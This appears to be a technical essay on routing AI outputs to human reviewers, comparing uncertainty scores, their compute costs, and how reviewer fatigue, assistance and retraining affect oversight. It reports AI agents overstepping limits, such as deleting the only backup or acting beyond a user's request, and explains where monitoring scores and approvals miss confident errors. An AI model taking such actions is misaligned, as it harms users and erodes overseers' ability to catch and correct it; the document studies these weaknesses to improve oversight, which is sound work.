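Even in the half of cases where the system was most confident, it disagreed with the doctor 5% to 10% of the time. A clinic that reviewed only the other half would miss these disagreements. All the acquisition criteria, along with semantic entropy and P(True), measure some form of uncertainty, so they are poorly suited to finding wrong answers that a model gives confidently.

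Gradient length fails here as it did on input D, because it is usually very small when the model is confident, whether or not the answer is right. Sampling more answers doesn't help if they all repeat the same mistake. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, and semantic uncertainty was low. Self-assessment has a similar weakness. The models that Kamat and colleagues tested gave an affirmative judgment on about 78% of questions, regardless of whether they answered correctly.

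Some confident errors leave traces inside the network. In Liang and colleagues' example, the model's internal features were close to a direction associated with uncertainty, even though its answers weren't uncertain. Kamat and colleagues report that the gradients of confident wrong answers point in measurably different directions from those of right answers. A trained detector could use such traces, but only if someone has already found and labelled similar errors.

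Harmful actions are even harder to find, because an action can be harmful without being a mistake about facts. Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent decides to delete the only backup. If each token of that command has a probability of 0.99, its perplexity score is 0.01. A harmless one-token choice between two equally likely temporary folders scores 0.69, so the system would ask a person about the folders but delete the backup without asking. Better estimates of the model's uncertainty wouldn't change this order, because none of the scores contains a term for harm. The operator has to select such actions for review by what they do, for example by sending every irreversible deletion to a reviewer regardless of its score.

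## What each criterion costs to compute

The criteria differ widely in how much computation they need. The basic unit is a forward pass, in which a network turns an input into a prediction. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass, which works from the loss back to the earliest layer. At each layer, it calculates how the loss depends on the layer's weights and, separately, on its inputs. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass through that layer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that a backward pass usually takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, though the ratio can range from one to three.

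### Counting passes

For an image classifier with 1,000 classes, entropy needs only the forward pass the system already runs, because it comes from the predicted probabilities. BALD needs ten forward passes if it uses ten ensemble members or ten dropout samples. Textbook EGL needs a gradient for every possible label, which means one forward pass and 1,000 backward passes.

Expected error reduction (EER) needs far more computation. Scoring one candidate means retraining the model once for each possible class and measuring the loss each time, as *Estimating Optimal Active Learning via Model Retraining Improvement* (2015) explains. If each retraining goes through 50,000 images ten times, and training on an image once takes as much computation as three forward passes, then 1,000 retrainings take the equivalent of 1.5 billion forward passes.

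| Criterion | Forward-pass equivalents per input |
|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 |
| BALD, K = 10 | 10 |
| EGL, all labels | 2,001 |
| EGL, last layer only | about 1 |
| EER | about 1.5 billion |

*Active Learning Using Uncertainty Information* (2017) groups expected model change with expected error reduction (EER) because one could measure the change by retraining the model on each possible label. Expected gradient length (EGL) replaces each retraining with one gradient. *Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction* (2022) also avoids retraining for EER, using posterior samples to estimate how each label would change the error on a validation set.

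The last-layer formula for EGL, derived earlier, uses only features and probabilities that the forward pass already produces. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, it takes a few thousand additions and multiplications, while the last layer itself takes about two million multiplications. BALD can also reuse the same features for all ten samples if only the last layer is Bayesian. But Toure and Stephens found that BALD no longer separated ignorance from noise when only the final part of the network was Bayesian.

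Pass counts leave out the training and storage an ensemble needs. Ten dropout passes use one set of weights, but a deep ensemble of ten needs ten training runs and ten sets of weights. For a language model with 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, ten sets of weights take up 160 gigabytes, compared with 16 for one set.

Instead of training an ensemble to measure disagreement, the operator could use the same training budget for one larger model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the two options at equal training compute and found that most ensembles predicted text worse than the larger model, though the gap generally shrank with scale. Choosing an ensemble can therefore mean more errors.

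### Scoring text

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce $10^{100}$ different 20-token answers, so no one can average gradients over all of them. The last-layer formula still works for a single token, but it then measures uncertainty about the next token instead of the whole answer.

The score from Grünefeld and colleagues, which uses only the model's own answer, needs one backward pass because they average the token probabilities before taking the gradient. Taking a separate gradient for each token would require 200 backward passes for a 200-token answer.

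Another option is to sample a few answers and average their gradient lengths. This average estimates EGL because the model samples answers in proportion to their probabilities. However, ten samples require generating ten more answers and running ten backward passes.

Kamat and colleagues use fixed replies such as "Sure" instead, so a system could send a question to a reviewer before the model writes anything.

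Grünefeld and colleagues timed their score against three methods that sample extra answers. The table gives seconds per question on one H100 GPU, a data-centre chip used to run AI models.

| Model | Gradient length | P(True) | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.12 | 7.14 | 10.67 | 11.29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.08 | 5.37 | 8.18 | 8.94 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.06 | 3.06 | 4.52 | 5.24 |
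| Phi-4 | 0.15 | 6.73 | 10.26 | 10.93 |

The gradient was 46 to 107 times as fast to compute as the two entropy methods and P(True). The entropy methods each sampled ten extra answers and P(True) sampled five, so from pass counts alone we would expect a much smaller gap. The gap is larger because a model writes a sampled answer one token at a time, while a backward pass handles all the tokens of a finished answer together. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) similarly warns that energy estimates from formulas are systematically wrong because they don't account for how fully the hardware is used.

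These times exclude generating the original answer, which every method needs. Ten samples from Llama 2 took 10.67 seconds, so one answer probably takes about 1.1 seconds. Adding that brings the totals to about 1.2 seconds for the gradient and 12.4 seconds for semantic entropy. By the same estimate, the gradient's speed advantage across all four models falls to between 7 and 11 times. It could shrink further for an operator who serves many users at once, because generating many answers together uses the hardware more efficiently.

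Kamat and colleagues report a smaller advantage, for a model with 3 billion parameters on an older GPU. A forward pass took 45 milliseconds, and adding their gradient method brought the total to 92 milliseconds, or 68 when it used only the last five layers. They list 225 milliseconds for sampling five answers and 450 for ten, exactly five and ten times the forward pass, so they seem to count a whole answer as one pass. That would greatly understate how long sampling takes.

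The 92-millisecond figure may also be too low. In the same paper, processing 1,000 questions took two to four hours on this kind of GPU, or 7 to 14 seconds per question.

### Memory and access to the weights

When a model only makes predictions, the software can discard each layer's outputs once later layers have used them. A backward pass needs all of these outputs, so memory use grows with the number of layers, their width and the number of inputs in a batch. The gradient also has one number for every parameter, so storing it for the 8-billion-parameter model takes another 16 gigabytes. A score based on the gradient's length can avoid most of that extra storage by adding up the squares of these numbers one layer at a time and discarding each layer's gradient afterwards.

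Training software normally adds together the gradients of all the examples in a batch, but a review score needs the length of each output's gradient. An operator who reuses ordinary training code may therefore have to process outputs one by one.

Computing gradients also requires access to the model's weights. A customer who uses a model through an API, a connection to the developer's servers, usually receives only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. That customer can't compute a gradient, switch on dropout or attach an adapter. They can still sample several answers or ask the model to judge its own work, but these are the slow methods in the table. If the API returns token probabilities, they can also use perplexity with almost no extra computation.

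Operators who have the weights may not need gradients either. Kamat and colleagues mention small classifiers that estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal features, with almost no extra computation per answer.

### Cheaper ensembles

Turning dropout on at test time avoids training more models. Grünefeld and colleagues ruled it out because their language models had not been trained with dropout, but *Distilling What Matters* (Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty, 2026) uses it anyway. The paper trains a small language model to imitate a large one, and uses BALD to skip batches where the large model is unusually uncertain and the small one isn't.

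For two large models, all 500 test sequences had BALD scores above zero at a dropout rate of 10%. These scores show that the dropout passes differ, but not that the model's ignorance is the cause. On one set of instructions, a large model scored 25.2 out of 100 for factual accuracy when the rule applied and 28.6 when it didn't, a gap that could be due to chance.

Three dropout passes lengthened one round of training on instructions by 42%, from 5,520 to 7,860 seconds, and seven passes nearly doubled it. On computer code, three passes increased training time by 170%. Sengupta and colleagues consider this acceptable for a one-off training job but unsuitable for very large models, long sequences or online use. For those cases they suggest entropy from a single pass, which approximates BALD if every dropout pass gives a nearly certain prediction. The approximation fails on ambiguous inputs such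 as the coin flip A, where entropy is high and BALD is zero.

Low-rank adapters save storage by keeping one large model fixed and training small corrections to its weights. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) attached five such adapters to an 8-billion-parameter model to guide a search for solutions to mathematical problems.

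In pilot runs, the adapters came to rely on nearly the same input directions within two or three rounds of training, and BALD fell almost to zero. Rewarding them for using different directions kept BALD 1,000 to 10,000 times higher. However, disagreement forced this way doesn't necessarily reflect uncertainty. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalized agreement in their ensembles, disagreement rose but the individual models got worse.

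Late branching saves training time by letting the members share the first part of a training run. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that if members branch after $b$ of $T$ units of training, the share of disagreement lost is approximately

$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

For an ensemble of ten, this gives:

| Shared part of training | Training cost, in full runs | Disagreement kept |
|---|---|---|
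| None | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 9.1 | 69% |
| 50% | 5.5 | 37% |
| 90% | 1.9 | 18% |

Sharing even the first tenth of training saves only 9% of the compute but loses 31% of the disagreement. The formula comes from small models that predict text one character at a time, and the last row extrapolates beyond the branching points tested. Adapters trained from a late branching point had only a quarter to a half as much disagreement as branches that trained all their weights.

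Less disagreement between versions of the model doesn't always make the review queue worse. Kirsch found with image models that a much smaller score can still rank inputs well. But all of these methods still require running every output through all $K$ versions.

### Paying for every output

In active learning, nobody is waiting for the scores, and retraining is often the larger expense. *MCAL* (2020) models its cost as proportional to

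$$|B|\left(\frac{|B|}{\delta}+1\right),$$

where $|B|$ is the final number of labelled examples and $\delta$ is the number added per round. Reaching 10,000 labels in rounds of 100 therefore costs about nine times as much computing as in rounds of 1,000. An expensive score may be worthwhile here if it reduces the number of labels or rounds.

A deployed system has to score every output, because the operator doesn't know which ones need review. At the Llama 2 timings, scoring a million answers a day would need about 131 GPUs running continuously for semantic entropy, but only one or two for gradient length.

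Computing the score also takes time, and someone chatting with a model may not accept an 11-second delay before each answer. Sampling the extra answers in parallel shortens the delay but needs more hardware. If mistakes are easy to undo, the system can release an answer and score it afterwards, but an agent that is about to delete files has to wait for the score.

### A cheap score first

An operator can reduce the average cost by applying a cheap score to everything and an expensive one only where the cheap score is high. If the cheap score costs $c_1$, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and a fraction $f$ of outputs reaches the expensive score, the average cost is

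$$c_1 + f c_2.$$

Computing token entropy for every answer and semantic entropy only for the top 10% reduces the number of GPUs needed from 131 to about 13. Riaz and colleagues cite a system that works this way within a single answer. When entropy is high, the system uses more compute to reconsider the next token, which happened on about 4% to 12% of tokens across eight models.

Filtering inputs by a single ensemble member's entropy before computing BALD can discard inputs with high BALD scores. BALD never exceeds the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, so filtering by that entropy at the same threshold would lose none of them, but calculating it already takes all $K$ passes. BALD can exceed a single member's entropy. On the disputed input B, the first member's entropy is 0.199 nats, while the ensemble's BALD score is 0.495. If the operator wants every input with BALD above 0.3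 and first discards those where this member's entropy is below 0.3, they will discard B without computing its BALD score.

Computing the score that takes more compute on a random sample of the discarded group would show how often the filter discards cases like B, but it would miss confident mistakes such as D, on which the members agree.

### Against the price of a reviewer's minute

Whether an expensive score is worth computing depends on what reviewers cost. Suppose a GPU costs \$3 an hour and a reviewer costs \$30 an hour, or 50 cents a minute. Scoring 1,000 Llama 2 answers by semantic entropy then costs about \$9.40, as much as 19 minutes of review. Scoring them by gradient length costs about 10 cents, as much as 12 seconds of review.

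If reviewers check 20 of those answers for a minute each, computing semantic entropy costs nearly as much as paying the reviewers. Without it, the operator could pay for 19 more reviews, almost doubling the number of answers checked. If reviewers check 200 answers, semantic entropy adds only about 9% to the cost of review, and a modest improvement in the queue could justify it.

Computing semantic entropy for all 1,000 answers costs less than \$10, the price of two minutes with a specialist who charges \$5 a minute. It recovers that cost if it avoids even one two-minute review that would have resulted from using a cheaper score.

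## How many cases to send to reviewers, and how to use their answers

Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs, 1,000 of them wrong, and reviewers have time to read 5,000. If the operator chose those 5,000 at random, reviewers would see about 50 of the errors.

We can estimate how much a score improves on this by assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width, with the curve for wrong answers shifted upwards. The AUROC then determines the distance between the curves, which is 1.19 standard deviations for an AUROC of 0.80. The 5,000 highest scores start 1.67 standard deviations above the average for right answers. They include 4.7% of the right answers and 31.5% of the wrong ones, so reviewers read 4,685 right answers and 315 wrong ones.

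| AUROC | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors missed | Reviews needed to catch half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random) | 50 | 4,950 | 950 | 50,000 |
| 0.63 | 120 | 4,880 | 880 | 32,000 |
| 0.80 | 315 | 4,685 | 685 | 12,000 |
| 0.86 | 440 | 4,560 | 560 | 6,800 |

Scores for language models cover this range, from 0.63 for Grünefeld and colleagues' best average on TruthfulQA to 0.86 for the best result in *Grad Detect*. Even at 0.86, reviewers miss more than half the errors, and catching 90% of the errors would take about 41,000 reviews.

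Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, and some work better near the top than the curves would imply. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) sends a query to a human expert when the model's written reasoning is unusually long. Deferring 7.5% of queries cut a Qwen3 model's error rate on the rest from 3% to 1%, so the deferred queries must have contained about two thirds of its errors. For DeepSeek R1, deferring 20% raised accuracy from 94% to 97%, and most of that gain came from the first 7.5%.

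A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how many of its cases people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability target.

An operator who can hire more reviewers should decide how many cases to review based on the last case's chance of being wrong, rather than the average across the queue. With an AUROC of 0.80, 6.3% of the 5,000 cases in the queue are wrong, but the 5,000th has only a 3.5% chance of being wrong. If a review costs 50 cents, reviewing that case is worthwhile when correcting an error saves more than about \$14. If an error costs \$50, the operator should continue until the chance of error falls to 1%, after about 28,000 reviews.

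### When some errors cost more than others

Suppose each error costs \$200 in 10,000 of the outputs and \$10 in the other 90,000. If 1% of each group is wrong, the errors cost \$29,000 in total. Ranking by the probability of error, with an AUROC of 0.80, catches 31.5% of the errors in each group and prevents about \$9,100 of the loss.

The operator could instead multiply each output's probability of error by the cost of an error. About 4,650 of the 5,000 reviews would then go to the high-stakes outputs. Reviewers would catch 86 of the 100 expensive errors and only 58 of the 900 cheap ones. They would find fewer than half as many errors as before, but prevent about \$17,800 in losses, almost twice as much.

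This multiplication only makes sense if the score is a probability. An operator who uses BALD or gradient length first has to use cases with known answers to measure how often outputs with each score are wrong.

### How carefully people check

These figures hold only if reviewers catch every error they read and never change a right answer. If they instead caught 80% of the wrong answers and overturned 5% of the right ones, then with an AUROC of 0.80 they would correct 252 errors and introduce 234, a net gain of only 18. With an AUROC of 0.86 the net gain would be 124, and with 0.63 reviewing would add 148 errors overall. A poor ranking leaves errors out of the queue and fills it with right answers that reviewers may change to wrong ones.

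For routine approvals, 80% is probably optimistic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve every step an AI agent takes stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans.

The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

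Anthropic published these results to support replacing most requests with an automatic check. The testers had no files of their own at risk, and those with the longest sessions may have been less careful from the start. Still, the results suggest that a person's approval is weak evidence that an action is safe.

The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught 6 of the 116 that it missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. So having people review only the commands the check allowed would have helped very little.

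Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said they became less careful over time and sometimes skipped review when rushed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

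Asking people less often may not be enough to make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven. Others first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the seven.

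Participants had approved most of the excessive actions that went ahead under the rules (133 of 148), so the rules themselves were rarely the cause. For 114 of the 140 rules, participants had chosen to have the agent ask them each time. The two groups' systems differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the study why the second group approved more.

Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls this the prevalence effect and warns that a majority vote may not remove it, because people who see the same low error rate tend to miss the same errors. In the 5,000-case queue, 2.4% of cases are wrong when the score has an AUROC of 0.63 and 8.8% when it has an AUROC of 0.86, so a better score may also make reviewers more alert. An operator could raise the error rate further by adding known errors to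 the queue, and could also measure how many of them reviewers catch.

Long queues can have a similar effect even if reviewers never tire. In the mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), a backlog makes each minute of review more valuable, so a sensible reviewer checks only cases with a higher risk of error. Reviewers therefore check more selectively when risky outputs are most common.

A review budget is therefore better measured in minutes than in cases. Suppose the team could read 5,000 cases for one minute each or 1,667 cases for three minutes each. With an AUROC of 0.80, the longer queue contains 315 errors and the shorter one 165. If careful reading catches 80% of the errors in the shorter queue, it finds 132. Quick reading has to catch at least 42% of the errors in the longer queue to match that. It would find only 43 at the 13.6% rate that Anthropic measured.

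### Too few reviewers, or work too hard to judge

Better ranking helps most when reviewers can judge the cases but don't have time to review them all. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that "scalable oversight" may refer to this problem of covering many inputs. They prefer "amplified oversight" for the problem of supervising systems whose work people find hard to judge. When the work is hard to judge, the cases a model defers may be the ones the reviewer also gets wrong.

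Jain and colleagues had a model and people check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. The model was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5% and the majority vote's fell to 71.3%. Using the human verdict on these 280 and the model's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same sentences to choose the confidence threshold for relying on people.

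The results were worse on harder material. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. They chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. The majority answer from three people was right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%.

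People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a system that always picked the better answer would have reached 78.0%. Sonnet was right and people were wrong on 15.5%. People therefore correctly answered about 37% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, but missed about 24% of those it got right. If these two rates were the same for every case, replacing Sonnet's answer with the human one would help only where Sonnet had at least a 39% chance of being wrong.

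No queue in the first table comes close to that. With an AUROC of 0.86, only 8.8% of the queued cases are wrong, so reviewers like these would do far more harm than good if their answers always replaced the model's. When a reviewer disagrees with the model, it could still be useful to ask someone with more expertise.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence score and other settings for choosing between the human and model answers. Even when they picked the best policy for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points lower than using only the human or only the model, whichever was more accurate. A learned deferral rule would face the same difficulty.

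#### What assistance adds

AI help can make reviewers more accurate overall but worse at finding the model's errors. In one setup, Shi and colleagues showed people three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but accuracy on questions Sonnet had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

In the second arrangement, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the cases Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People also recognized 89.7% of unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help. These comparisons between conditions don't prove that the help caused the drop, but the drop is worrying when a reviewer's job is to catch the model's errors.

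Jain and colleagues found that assistance worked better when it left out the model's opinion. Showing people the model's verdict, reasoning and confidence led them to rely on the model too much. Showing only search results and quotations from sources raised the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. As people gained practice, though, this stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance became harmful.

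In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found no overall advantage for simple oversight protocols when evaluators knew that the model was usually right. In one of their two studies, though, showing arguments for both answers improved accuracy where the model was wrong. They also reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic research and concluded that its evaluators had probably benefited from knowledge the models lacked. That advantage will shrink as models improve.

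Reviewers' abilities may also decline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI systems weakens the skills that oversight requires.

### When the answers become training data

A reviewer's answer can also train the next version of the model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. An ensemble of models predicted these preferences, and the acquisition criterion was to ask people about the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

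"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared choosing pairs by disagreement with choosing them at random, and on some tasks choosing by disagreement gave worse results. The paper calls the criterion a crude approximation and says that it would ideally ask the questions with the highest expected value of information. Collecting all the comparisons at the start, instead of throughout training, also worked badly. For example, an agent trained this way to play Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any.

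Once answers become training data, the value of a review is the error it corrects now plus the errors it prevents later. In the notation used earlier for deferral, with $N$ for the number of inputs the retrained model will answer,

$$V(x) = \underbrace{A(x) + E(x) - L(x)}_{\text{corrected now}} + \underbrace{N \cdot \mathrm{EER}(x)}_{\text{prevented later}} - c.$$

As before, $A$ is the loss from ambiguity, $E$ the regret, $L$ the reviewer's expected loss, $c$ the cost of the review, and EER the expected error reduction.

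In the earlier example of EER, a rare kind of input had a regret of 0.4 and an EER of 0.0002, and a common kind had a regret of 0.1 and an EER of 0.005. If the reviewer does as well as the best possible predictor and the retrained model will answer $N$ inputs, reviewing the rare input is worth $0.4 + 0.0002N$ and reviewing the common one is worth $0.1 + 0.005N$, before subtracting costs. The rare input is therefore the better choice only when $N$ is less than about 63.

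That example assumed a single label halves the regret on its kind of input. If a label removed only 1% of that regret, the switch would come at about 3,100 inputs. Most deployed models process far more inputs than that, so the second term can easily dominate when the operator retrains the model.

| Situation | Criterion that fits best |
|---|---|
| No retraining, reviewer always right | Plain predictive uncertainty |
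| No retraining, reviewer as good as the best predictor, log loss | BALD, if the posterior is accurate |
| No retraining, reviewer's skill varies between cases | A separate deferral criterion |
| Retraining, many future inputs | An estimate of EER |
| Retraining, both terms matter | The full sum |

BALD is related to both terms, but it can overvalue obscure inputs for training and undervalue ambiguous ones for review. Expected gradient length (EGL), which has no row of its own, could replace plain uncertainty where feature norms are similar. It would estimate the second term only if large updates usually improved the model's other answers.

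#### Giving informative cases a discount

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar turn a sum like this into a practical rule in *Online Decision Mediation* (2023). Their system sees a person's decision, such as a junior doctor's diagnosis, and can accept it, replace it with the model's or ask an expert. Only the expert's answers become training data. The system chooses the option with the lowest expected loss, as in Chow's rule, but reduces the cost of asking when BALD is high:

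$$c'(x) = c\,\big(1 - \kappa\, g(\mathrm{BALD}(x))\big).$$

The function $g$ converts BALD into an upper bound on how much the reviewer's answer could reduce the model's future error, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the discount. Suppose the penalty for asking is 0.5 and the best available answer has a 0.4 chance of being wrong. The system wouldn't ask at the full penalty, but a 30% discount lowers the penalty to 0.35, which is below 0.4, so it asks. As the model learns, BALD falls and the discount disappears.

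In tests on six tasks, including the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, this rule had a lower total regret than the alternatives. One alternative asked the expert about as often but ignored how informative each case was, so the gain didn't come just from asking more. The advantage shrank as the expert's answers became noisier. These results are some of the best evidence for using an acquisition criterion in deployment, although BALD only adjusts the penalty for asking, and the decision still depends on plain uncertainty.

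#### The deferred cases may teach the wrong things

If reviewers see only the least certain outputs, the new training data will mostly be cases that the next model would defer anyway. In *Value-Aware Active Learning* (2023), Sayin, Yang and colleagues score a right answer as 1, a deferral as 0 and a wrong answer as $-k$. The classifier should then answer only when its confidence exceeds $k/(k+1)$, which is 0.89 for $k = 8$. Labels for inputs on which the classifier's confidence is 0.5 do little to improve its decisions near 0.89.

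For a classifier of hateful tweets with $k = 8$, choosing training examples by uncertainty gave an average value of 0.19 per tweet, compared with 0.41 for random selection and 0.50 for choosing examples with confidence close to the deferral threshold. Uncertainty did better than random selection (0.90 against 0.87) when the classifier had to answer everything and errors carried no penalty. An operator who retrains on reviewers' answers may therefore gain more from cases just below the deferral threshold than from the most uncertain ones.

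Reviewers' mistakes are also more serious in training data, because the retrained model may repeat them. In *SoQal*, Kiyasseh, Zhu and Clifton (2020) imitated tired or unsure clinicians by changing some labels at random. Their system learns when to ask a clinician for a label and when to use the model's own prediction instead. On one set of heart recordings with correct labels, it achieved an AUROC of 0.707, close to the 0.713 from always asking. A simpler rule, which asked whenever entropy was high, achieved 0.584. With 5% of the labels changed, the system scored about 0.66 and the entropy rule about 0.53. But across the five datasets tested, the system did no better than simpler rules on one and worse on another.

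### Near-duplicates, hard cases and refusals

Retraining changes the value of reviewing similar cases. For example, the two members of the ensemble gave opposite predictions on input B, each with 95% confidence. Two copies of B each have a BALD score of 0.495 nats, for a total of 0.99. But their labels together provide only 0.61 nats of information about which member to believe, so the second label adds just 0.12.

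Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, choose a batch of inputs by the information that all their labels would provide together:

$$I(y_1, \dots, y_b;\, \theta \mid x_1, \dots, x_b).$$

Comparing every possible batch would take far too long, so BatchBALD adds one input at a time, each time picking the one that adds the most information. On a collection of handwritten digits in which every image appeared three times with slight noise, BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD still worked well. On the original digits, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 for BALD.

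In a review queue, the duplicates that BatchBALD skips would still need correcting. If the cases are equivalent, the operator can apply one reviewer's answer to all of them. If 20 identical outputs have a 30% chance of being wrong, reviewing one would then correct six errors on average instead of 0.3. If the cases differ in a detail that matters, reusing the answer would spread a wrong answer to all 20.

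#### Labelling hard cases so the model need not predict them

Active learning and deferral are most similar when the set of inputs is fixed. In *Efficient Biological Data Acquisition Through Inference Set Design*, Neporozhnii, Roy and colleagues (2024) consider a laboratory that needs a result for every compound in a library. It can test some compounds and use a model to predict the results for the rest. Testing a compound that is hard for the model to predict helps even if the test doesn't improve the model, because that compound no longer needs a prediction.

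In a dataset of about 134,000 small molecules, once the laboratory had results for the hardest 30%, the model predicted the rest almost perfectly. Selecting molecules by low confidence and by BALD both worked. Accuracy on separate test molecules was about the same for all selection methods, so most of the gain came from removing hard cases from the set the model had to predict. The savings were smaller in a large biological dataset, where reaching 98% accuracy still required testing about 80% of the compounds.

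The method also gives a rule for when to stop. If confidence ranks the cases correctly, the latest batch should be harder than everything that remains, so the model's accuracy on that batch is a cautious estimate for the rest. Suppose reviewers have checked 20,000 of 100,000 outputs, and the model was right on 97% of the last batch. Overall accuracy should then be at least

$$\frac{20{,}000 + 0.97 \times 80{,}000}{100{,}000} = 97.6\%,$$

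apart from sampling error. The rule assumes that reviewers are always right and that the model's errors aren't concentrated among its most confident answers, and both assumptions can fail.

#### When the reviewer declines

A doctor may refuse to order a biopsy that an algorithm selects as informative. *SEL-BALD* (Gao, Yin and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024) therefore multiplies a case's BALD score by $e(x)$, the probability that the person will agree to label it. A case with a BALD score of 0.5 and a 5% chance of acceptance scores 0.025, while a case with a BALD score of 0.2 and an 80% chance scores 0.16.

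Since the operator doesn't know $e(x)$ in advance, the method trains a second model to predict it. It then adds a term for how much the person's decision would teach this second model:

$$e(x)\,\mathrm{BALD}(x) + \mathrm{BALD}_{\text{reviewer}}(x).$$

At first, the second term makes the system more likely to try cases where it can't predict the person's decision. The term shrinks to almost nothing once the system can predict those decisions.

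Learning not to send cases that reviewers tend to decline makes sense for collecting training data, but it could be dangerous as a deferral rule. A reviewer might decline the cases that are unpleasant, slow or hard to judge, and the system would stop sending them. In deployment a declined case still needs an answer, so it should go to another reviewer or to a safe default.

#### Using gradients to choose unfamiliar inputs

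*Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to find unfamiliar inputs that people should label. It computes the gradient for each new input, using the model's own prediction as the label, and subtracts the average gradient of the training data. It then finds the direction in which these differences are largest across all new inputs, and scores each input by the squared length of its difference in that direction.

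A person labels each selected image with one of the known classes or "none of these". The images with known classes are used to retrain the classifier, and the others to train a detector for unfamiliar inputs. For a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, this method's accuracy on noisy versions of the photographs was 5.82 percentage points higher than that of SCONE, an earlier method that doesn't ask people for labels. The share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones was also 15.16 points lower on average.

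Some of this gain must come from having human labels at all. The score also compares each gradient with the training data, while EGL uses only the gradient's length, and this difference probably matters. The score needs a collection of new inputs to find the right direction, so it suits a weekly selection of cases for labelling better than an immediate decision about one output. Like EGL, it would miss very confident mistakes.

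### Auditing the outputs nobody flagged

If reviewers read only high-scoring outputs, nobody finds out how often the low-scoring ones are wrong. In the queue with an AUROC of 0.80, the operator sees 315 errors among 5,000 cases. The other 95,000 outputs could contain 685 errors, none, or several thousand, and the operator would see the same result. Retraining on the reviewers' answers doesn't solve this. Jarrett and colleagues note that a system that defers only when uncertain may never have a confident mistake corrected, and so may keep repeating it.

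Growing volume can hide the problem further. In *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an institution with $V$ outputs, an error rate $p$ and a chance $d$ of detecting each error sees $Vpd$ errors and misses $Vp(1-d)$. With 100,000 outputs, an error rate of 1% and a detection rate of 30%, it sees 300 errors and misses 700. If the volume doubles and the overstretched reviewers detect only 15% of errors, the institution still sees 300 but misses 1,700.

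Reviewing a random sample of the accepted outputs lets the operator estimate how many errors the queue misses. Suppose the operator uses 4,500 reviews on the highest-scoring outputs and the other 500 on a random sample of the remaining 95,500. The shorter queue catches about 297 errors instead of 315, and the sample should find about four, so sampling reduces the number of errors caught by about 14.

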